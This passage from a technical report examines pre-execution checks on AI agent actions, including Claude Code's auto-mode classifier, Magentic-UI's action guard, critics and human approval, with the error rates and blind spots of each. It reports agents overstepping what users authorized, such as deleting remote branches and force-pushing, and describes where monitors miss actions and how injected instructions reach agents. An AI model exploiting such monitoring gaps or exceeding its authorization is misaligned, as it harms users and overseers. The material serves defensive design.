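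Precision can mislead when most calls are wrong, as a separate test of the slow track shows. On conversations with several turns, SPARC had a precision of 94.4 percent, a recall of 90.5 percent and an accuracy of 86.6 percent. If a positive is a wrong call, these figures imply that about 90 percent of the calls were wrong and that SPARC flagged about half of the good ones. A check that flagged every call would have had a precision of about 90 percent. On single-turn requests, where about a third of the calls were wrong, SPARC's recall was 76.5 percent, and the results imply that it flagged only 8 percent of the good calls. The two tests used different judges, Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference.

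Wright and colleagues evaluated the complete loop on the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. They report pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of k attempts. For GPT-4o, pass^1 rose from 0.470 to 0.485 and pass^4 from 0.260 to 0.300. The published figures fit 50 tasks with four attempts each, which gives these counts:

| Agent | Successful attempts out of 200 | Tasks completed all four times, out of 50 |
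|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 94 → 97 | 13 → 15 |
| GPT-4o mini, with GPT-4o as judge | 35 → 37 | 1 → 4 |
| Mistral Large, up to 35 steps | 16 → 20 | 0 → 0 |
| Mistral Large, up to 60 steps | 24 → 26 | 0 → 2 |

Every total rose or stayed the same, but the gains are small enough that chance could explain much of them. The documentation's 300 percent improvement for GPT-4o mini is a change from one task to four. JevAct, which checks calls against the airline's own records, raised GPT-4.1's success rate on 50 airline tasks by 22 points. The agents differ, but the contrast suggests that specific rules can help more than general questions to a judge.

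### Magentic-UI: a label for each type of action

Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. In it, a rule decides which actions need a judge at all. As Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Magentic-UI*, the developer gives every type of action one of three labels, and the system's action guard treats each label differently:

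- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file. The guard asks the user to approve the action.
- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling. The action runs at once.
- **Maybe irreversible**, such as clicking a button. A model judges whether the action needs the user's approval.

Labeling actions takes almost no time, and only those whose type doesn't reveal their effect go to the judge. But the "maybe" group includes clicks, which make up much of what a GUI agent does, so how many judge calls the labels save depends on how often the agent scrolls, reads or waits.

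On the coffee screen, the guard's judge should let the agent select the extra-large cup, because the user can change the size later. It should stop the agent at the payment button, where the user has a chance to notice the wrong size. The judge doesn't assess progress, so a developer who also wants to catch the mistake earlier needs a second judge that does.

Twelve people tried the system on tasks such as ordering a pizza. Participants supported approvals for payments, emails and subscriptions, but six thought approving each item added to the cart was unnecessary. Others were content with the number of approvals or wanted more than strictly necessary. An item in a cart is easy to remove, so by the guard's own standard the judge should not have required approval for adding one.

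Mozannar and colleagues also ran 24 attack scenarios, and none succeeded against the default configuration. That configuration included isolated containers, user approval of new plans, and a separate browser without saved logins, so the result doesn't show how many harmful actions the guard would have caught by itself.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It originally asked the user to approve most commands and file changes. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, replaces most of these requests with a judge that Anthropic calls a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

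1. **Safe tools and user rules.** A fixed list allows tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search text. The user's own rules can allow further commands.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can write and edit files in the project folder without a judge, because the user can review and reverse those changes through version control.
3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes outside the project go to the classifier.

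The classifier has two stages. The first is told to block when in doubt and answers yes or no in a single token. If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same input, except for the final instruction, and reasons step by step before it decides. The system can reuse nearly all of the first stage's processing, so most of the extra computation goes to writing out the reasoning.

The first two tiers keep s low for ordinary coding. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation as of November 2026, most of the overhead comes from shell commands and network operations. Each check sends the proposed action and part of the transcript to the classifier and waits for a reply. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now runs the check as part of the agent's own model requests, so no separate request is needed.

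Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that individual and Team subscribers would no longer pay for the classifier's tokens.

The classifier judges whether an action is authorized, regardless of whether it helps with the task. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tries to delete a batch of branches from the remote server. The user may want this, but may have meant only local copies, so the classifier should block the deletion. In another, the user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, which could belong to someone else. Running the wrong test doesn't help the user, but the classifier should allow it because it is usually harmless and within the agent's authority.

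### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors itself, using its model Sonnet 4.6. The harmless actions came from 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The dangerous ones were 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user authorized and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

| Stages in use | False block rate, real calls | Miss rate, real overeager actions | Miss rate, synthetic data leaks |
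|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions that the first stage blocked. It can't catch a dangerous action that the first stage allowed, and each dangerous action it clears is a new miss. This is the "both object" policy from the previous section, with the checks run in sequence.

The tradeoff is favorable because the second stage upheld about 89 percent of the correct flags on overeager actions (83 divided by 93.4) but only about 5 percent of the false ones (0.4 divided by 8.5).

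If 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous, the first stage alone would stop about 9 of them, along with 849 harmless calls. Both stages together would stop about 8 dangerous calls and 40 harmless ones. The second stage therefore lets through about one more dangerous call but prevents about 809 needless blocks, which is worthwhile unless a missed dangerous call does more than about 780 times as much harm as a needless block. Deleting a production database could easily do that much harm, and Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

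Running the second stage only on flagged actions also saves money. At a flag rate of about 8.5 percent, a second stage that costs ten times as much as the first raises the average cost of judging an action by 85 percent. Running the second stage on every action would cost ten times as much as running the first stage alone.

The 17 percent figure is uncertain because it is based on 9 misses in only 52 cases, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 30 percent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude mistakes that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, it treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history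 of a shared repository.

Later results are better but come from different tests. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had fallen from 12 to 7 percent after improvements. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in a study that compared it with human approval. By November, the default classifier was Sonnet 5, so the March figures no longer describe the current system.

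The share of sessions with a denial doesn't show whether the blocks were useful or false. At Gusto, a business software company, about 10 percent of session transcripts contained a denial, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false block rate of 0.4 percent, a session in which the classifier judges 26 harmless actions has a 10 percent chance of at least one false block.

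### What the classifier doesn't read

In the original design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's text or the tool results. Anthropic withheld the agent's text because it could contain a persuasive justification, such as a claim that the user had already approved the action. It withheld the tool results to keep out prompt injections, as Google does with web content in Chrome. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

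Anthropic also tried showing the classifier the agent's text and the tool results, which made it worse on the overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read. Leaving out the user's messages along with the agent's text and the tool results gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that the user had plainly requested, because it couldn't see the requests.

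The classifier doesn't see tool results, so if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation to protect against injected text.

Since then, Anthropic has given the classifier some facts that ordinary software can check. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether the project has uncommitted changes and passes the result to the classifier. Anthropic credits the improvement on Apollo's attacks mainly to such context, which also includes whether a repository is public. Rules can therefore supply a judge with evidence as well as select which actions to send it.

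### Actions that never reach the judge

All of these savings depend on the rules sending the right actions on. If a rule wrongly lists an action as safe, the quality of the judge doesn't matter. Let q be the share of wrong actions that reach the judge, and R the judge's recall on them. If the rules block none of the others, the recall of the whole system is

recall = q × R.

If only 80 percent of dangerous actions go to a judge that catches 83 percent of those it receives (R), overall recall falls to 66 percent. Even a perfect judge would reach only 80 percent. A test that covers only the actions sent to the judge would still give a recall of 83 percent, so developers also need to label a sample of the actions that weren't sent.

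*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. In those tests, 36.8 percent of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, and the whole system let through 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped.

Labeling actions by type has the same weakness. A developer might label typing as never irreversible because the agent can delete the text. That label is wrong on a page that saves and sends each entry immediately, but Magentic-UI would still not send the action to its judge.

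Users can create such gaps themselves. Someone tired of approving commands one at a time may add a rule that allows a whole class of them. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule allowing shell commands. Some of these rules allow any command, and many more allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad in practice. If such rules stayed in force, the classifier would never receive the commands that could do the most damage.

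Auto mode therefore suspends rules it recognizes as this broad and restores them when the user leaves the mode. A narrow rule, such as one that allows a single test command, stays in force. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of overly broad rules will never be complete. Edits to certain protected files also go to the classifier, even if a user's rule allows them.

Rules can also make the system stricter. Engineers at Nuro forbid recursive deletes, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. If a restriction is too broad, the agent loses time or a person gets a needless question, whereas an overly broad rule that allows actions can let a harmful one run unchecked. Developers should therefore send an action to the judge when they are unsure which list it belongs on.

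## What happens after an action is rejected

Rejecting an action doesn't finish the task. It helps only if what comes next is better than the blocked action, and that often isn't so: BacktrackAgent's retries spoiled right actions at the same rate as they repaired wrong ones. A system can respond to a rejection in five basic ways:

| Response | Works best when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the format automatically | The action has only one sensible reading | The repair changes the meaning |
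| Return the reason and ask for another action | The agent can fix the fault itself | A false objection talks the agent out of a right action |
| Choose among several candidates | At least one of them is probably right | All of them share the same mistake |
| Stop the task | The request itself is harmful | One false alarm ends a good run |
| Ask a person | Only the user knows the answer | The person approves without reading |

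Automatic repair is the easiest way to handle a rejected action. If the agent enters the number of coffees as "1", in quotation marks, and the tool expects a plain number, software can remove the quotation marks and run the call. It shouldn't fill in a missing delivery date or replace "small" with "medium", because it would be guessing. It should also report what it changed, because an unreported bad repair is a fault that produces no error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), six models treated a fault as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8 percent when the tool returned a well-formed wrong value.

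GAIA chooses among candidate actions, which keeps criticism out of the agent's history. But if the agent has misread the request, every candidate may contain the same mistake, such as picking the wrong cup size.

Stopping the agent after a rejected action often leaves the user's task unfinished. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard, based on Qwen3.5-9B, that can answer "proceed", "refuse" or "update". With "update", the guard gives written feedback and asks the agent for a new plan. They tested it on tasks where an attacker had inserted an extra instruction. With this guard, averaged over four agents, attacks succeeded 10 percent of the time instead of 74, and the agents completed 69 percent of the users' own tasks instead of 28. When the untrained Qwen model served as the guard, attacks succeeded only about 5 percent of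 the time, but the agents completed just 26 percent of the users' tasks because the model mostly refused.

In 93.4 percent of the cases where the guard returned "update", it returned "proceed" or "refuse" after one revision. If it has returned neither after three revisions, the system ends the task without running the tool. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a plugin for Google's Agent Development Kit also retries a failed tool up to three times.

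Retries need a limit because each one gives a wrong action another chance to get through. If an agent keeps proposing wrong actions and the judge has an independent 60 percent chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets through within three attempts is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent. When the attempts run out on an irreversible action, the system should stop or ask a person instead of running the last proposal.

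### Why "missing field: date" is easier to act on

When a rule rejects an action, the error message can show what is wrong and how to fix it. An agent that reads "missing field: date" can add the date, and the action will then pass that rule. A judge's objection can be harder to act on. If a judge objects that a booking "does not seem to advance the task", the agent has to work out which part is wrong and what the judge would accept, and the judge may be mistaken.

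*LH-Bench* (2026) found that coding agents turning designs into websites recovered from more than 85 percent of errors that came with structured, compiler-style messages, but from only 17 percent of ambiguous configuration problems. Some of the gap must come from the problems themselves, since a typing error is usually easier to fix than a bad configuration.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, separated the message from the problem. They made a tool call fail, saved the state, and let five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, continue from it with different error texts. The models' average recovery rates were:

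| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and a repair within the agent's reach |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Missing required field | 86% | 88% | 88% |
| Expired credentials | 61% | 82% | 84% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Rate limit reached | 59% | 5% | 88% |

Naming the missing field barely helped, because these models could detect the omission from their own call. The message mattered when the problem was outside the call, so a rule's feedback is most useful when it includes something the agent can't see, such as that the shop has run out of large cups. Knowing the cause can also make an agent give up. In this experiment, most agents stopped when they learned of a rate limit, even though calling again immediately would have worked.

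Suggesting a repair can make recovery less likely if the agent can't carry it out. When credentials had expired, adding a terminal command to the feedback lowered recovery from 82 to 45 percent because the agents had no terminal. GPT-6 Astra's recovery fell from 75 to 6 percent, even though it had a login tool. A wrong suggestion that the agents could carry out barely lowered recovery, to 81 percent. Feedback from a rule or a judge should therefore suggest only steps that the agent's tools allow.

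Recovery advice isn't always better than a neutral reminder. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared the two after tool errors. In three comparisons, advice changed the success rate by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 percentage points. On related tasks, a revised version of the advice produced 161 correct results in 192 runs, compared with 142 for neutral feedback.

A judge that gives a specific objection at least prevents some pointless retries. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), agents that received only a generic block kept retrying, and the false block rate was 9.4 percent. That rate fell to 2.9 percent when the judge explained what was wrong.

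A false objection can do more damage than a wasted retry. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), which tested GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, shows that agents wrongly accused of a mistake may undo correct work. Requiring new, checkable evidence before an agent reversed verified work cut the severity of false confessions by about 57 percent. Blocking destructive calls until the agent cited such evidence, or the user confirmed again, cut overcorrection by about 72 percent. A judge's false flag puts the agent in a similar position, so the feedback should let the agent defend its action and propose it again.

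### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested whether an accurate critic makes agents more successful. Their critic, a trained version of the small model Qwen3-0.6B, uses the run so far to predict whether the task will fail. If the predicted probability of failure is above 60 percent, the system either undoes the last action and asks for another, or leaves the action in place and adds a warning. The system can intervene up to three times per task.

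The critic doesn't judge whether individual actions are wrong or stop them before they run, so the results apply to screening only by analogy. In both cases, though, an agent can react badly to an objection.

On tasks it hadn't seen in training, the critic had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94. This means that, given one random step from a failed run and one from a successful run, the critic gives the step from the failed run the higher risk score 94 percent of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold a developer sets, and it doesn't measure what the agent does after a warning.

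The table shows success rates with the critic's raw probabilities on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks:

| Agent and benchmark | No critic | Undo and retry | Warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-4.7, HotPotQA | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B, HotPotQA | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, HotPotQA | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
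| GLM-4.7, ALFWorld | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B, ALFWorld | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, ALFWorld | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

With the same critic and the same response, one agent's HotPotQA score didn't change and another's fell by 26 points. The critic was most accurate on Qwen-3-8B's runs, with an AUROC of 0.98, but still lowered that agent's score. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks (unrelated to the judge of the same name), every variant made every agent perform worse.

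### When intervention pays

Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails without the critic. Let r be the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The agent's success rate is 1 − p without the critic and (1 − p)(1 − d) + pr with it, so the change is

pr − (1 − p)d.

This is positive when pr > (1 − p)d. Adding pd to both sides gives p(r + d) > d, or

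p > d / (r + d).

In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B answered 58 correctly by itself. Intervention corrected 7 of the 42 failures (r = 17 percent) and turned 11 of the 58 successes into failures (d = 19 percent). At these rates, intervention improves accuracy only if the agent's failure rate without it is above a threshold of 53 percent. The agent's failure rate was 42 percent, so intervention reduced the number of correct answers from 58 to 54.

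On ALFWorld, by contrast, intervention helped. In a 50-task pilot, Qwen-3-8B failed 89 percent of the time. The critic rescued about 12 percent of failing runs (r) and ruined about 56 percent of successful ones (d). With these rates, intervention should help when the failure rate is above 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82 percent. The expected change is 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56, a gain of 4.7 points, which is what the team measured. The critic helped despite the high d because only about 11 percent of runs would have succeeded without it.

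That match doesn't test the formula, because on the tasks used to measure r and d, the condition only restates that the critic rescued more runs than it spoiled. It becomes a prediction when a developer applies the rates to new tasks. On the full set of 202 tasks, where the agent failed 94 percent of the time, the pilot's rates imply a gain of about 8 points, but the best variant gained 2.8. The rates correctly predicted a gain but greatly overestimated its size, probably in part because the pilot's value of d seems to rest on only 16 successful runs.

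The paper's pooled counts need even more caution. They show intervention rescuing 58 of GLM-4.7's runs and spoiling 13 on HotPotQA and GAIA, yet the model's success rate rose on neither benchmark. For MiniMax-M2.1, the text reports 7.3 spoiled runs for every rescued one, but the rates in the same table give about 3. The practical advice still holds, which is to run 50 to 100 tasks with and without the check and compare the results before deploying it.

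### Simple rules against the learned critic

To find out how much the critic's predictions contributed, Vasudev and colleagues replaced them with simple rules for when to undo an action. The agent was Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA:

| When the system intervenes | Success |
|---|---:|
| Never | 57.0% |
| Critic predicts failure, threshold 70% | 54.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| Critic predicts failure, threshold 60% | 51.0% |
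| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| At random, on 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At random, on 50% of steps | 41.7% |

At the 60 percent threshold, the critic did only 2 points better than random interruptions at the same rate. The paper concludes that most of the harm comes from interrupting the agent at all. That is plausible, but the critic's advantage may be larger than 2 points, since the same setting averaged 54.7 percent over three runs in the main results.

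Waiting until after step 5 to interrupt the agent worked almost as well as the best critic because early interruptions caused the damage. In every spoiled run the team found, the agent alone would have succeeded within two steps. In one case, the agent immediately identified the "Roseanne" star who appears in *Scream 2*. The critic objected, the agent started searching, the critic objected to the search, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3.3 to 46.1 percent, so loops like this caused much of its collapse.

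The standard warning told the agent only that its action might lead to failure. In another test, the agent's own model wrote a longer explanation. The longer explanation raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 49.7 to 54.0 percent, still below its score without a critic, and lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 36.7 to 24.7 percent. Unlike a message that the large cups have run out, the explanation contained no new evidence, only the agent's guess at why the critic had objected.

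A better critic would have brought limited gains. If the system had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success would have risen by 4 to 8 points. Always choosing the better of two complete runs would have added 7 to 11 points. Completing a task twice is suitable for answering questions, but an agent ordering coffee would place two orders.

### Why OS-Oracle's retries helped

Retries before execution have improved results elsewhere. Wu and colleagues used OS-Oracle-7B to screen each action of the GUI agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B. When it rejected an action, the agent had to propose another, with at most three attempts. Success on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, rose from 29.2 to 31.0 percent. The gain is six or seven tasks out of roughly 360, so some of it could be chance, but the agent also improved on the phone benchmark AndroidWorld.

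The failure rate is one likely reason. UI-TARS failed 71 percent of the OSWorld tasks, so by the condition above, screening helps if d is less than 2.4 times r. For Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, screening helps only if d is less than three-quarters of r.

The agent's failure rate can't be the only reason intervention helps or hurts. Qwen-3-8B failed 81 percent of the GAIA tasks, and intervention still hurt it. When the OS-Oracle team used GPT-4o as the judge, with the same agent and benchmarks, success tended to fall. On OS-Critic Bench, GPT-4o blocks more good actions than OS-Oracle-7B does, with similar recall. Vasudev and colleagues call the critic's accuracy a secondary factor, but in the OS-Oracle tests, changing the judge was enough to turn a gain into a loss.

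The type of objection probably matters too. OS-Oracle judges a single action before it runs, so if it rejects a click on the wrong cup, the agent can click another without having to undo anything. A prediction that the whole task will fail doesn't identify anything to change. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

Some errors also need no intervention. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 1,403 errors in computer and web tasks, and the agents recovered from 725 (52 percent) by themselves, often within a few steps. Interrupting an agent that would have recovered anyway can't raise r, but it can confuse the agent.

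In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to predict whether an objection would help. GPT-5.5 labeled steps in recorded coding runs using what happened afterward, and human reviewers rejected a quarter of the interventions it proposed. A large model with access to the outcomes then taught small models to judge steps without them. Before each action, the small judge lets it run, sends it back with feedback, or pauses for human input.

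Task completion rose by up to 14 percent on a benchmark of 50 coding tasks and by up to 10 percent on 100 tasks with missing details. The labels are still partly guesswork, because the runs were recorded without objections and don't show what the agent would have done after one.

### The person as tie-breaker

When an action passes the rule-based checks but a model-based judge rejects it, the system can ask the user. This is clearly right when only the user knows the answer, such as whether an extra-large coffee would be acceptable. But people are bad at spotting a dangerous command in a stream of harmless ones.

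In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text of the prompt had changed. Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic's published counts give this table:

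| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Human testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89 percent. If the testers had been able to overrule every block, the two together would have stopped only 137 commands, or 13 percent. If the testers had instead reviewed only what the classifier allowed, the two would have stopped 6 more commands than the classifier alone. The testers also became less attentive during a session, stopping about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

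The study has clear limits. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. The study measured only missed dangers, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead.

The dangerous prompt looked like all the others, which matters most for tie-breaking. A question that appears only when two checks disagree would be rarer and could describe the problem, so people might read it more carefully. Anthropic's usage data offer some support for this. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests, though this may be because plans need more changes.

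When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule the action matched, and looks for a safer way. Auto mode pauses and prompts the user for permission only after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users can't change either limit.

The two limits detect different problems. At the false block rate of 0.4 percent that Anthropic measured in March, a session would need about 5,000 harmless calls to reach 20 false blocks. Three false blocks in a row would almost never happen if they were independent, so when they do happen, they probably share a cause. According to Anthropic's documentation, the usual cause is that the classifier lacks some fact about the user's systems. The user can supply that fact, but another retry can't.

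The handover only works if someone is there. Under the original rule, a run without a user ended when it reached a limit. As of November 2026, the agent keeps working in that case, but the blocked action still doesn't run.

Auto mode also limits what a person's approval covers. To lift a block on a force-push, the user has to name the branch, not just write "you can force-push" in the conversation. The approval normally covers one action. A coffee app could make its approvals similarly specific by asking "You asked for a large coffee, but the cart has an extra-large. Order it anyway?" instead of "Allow this action?"
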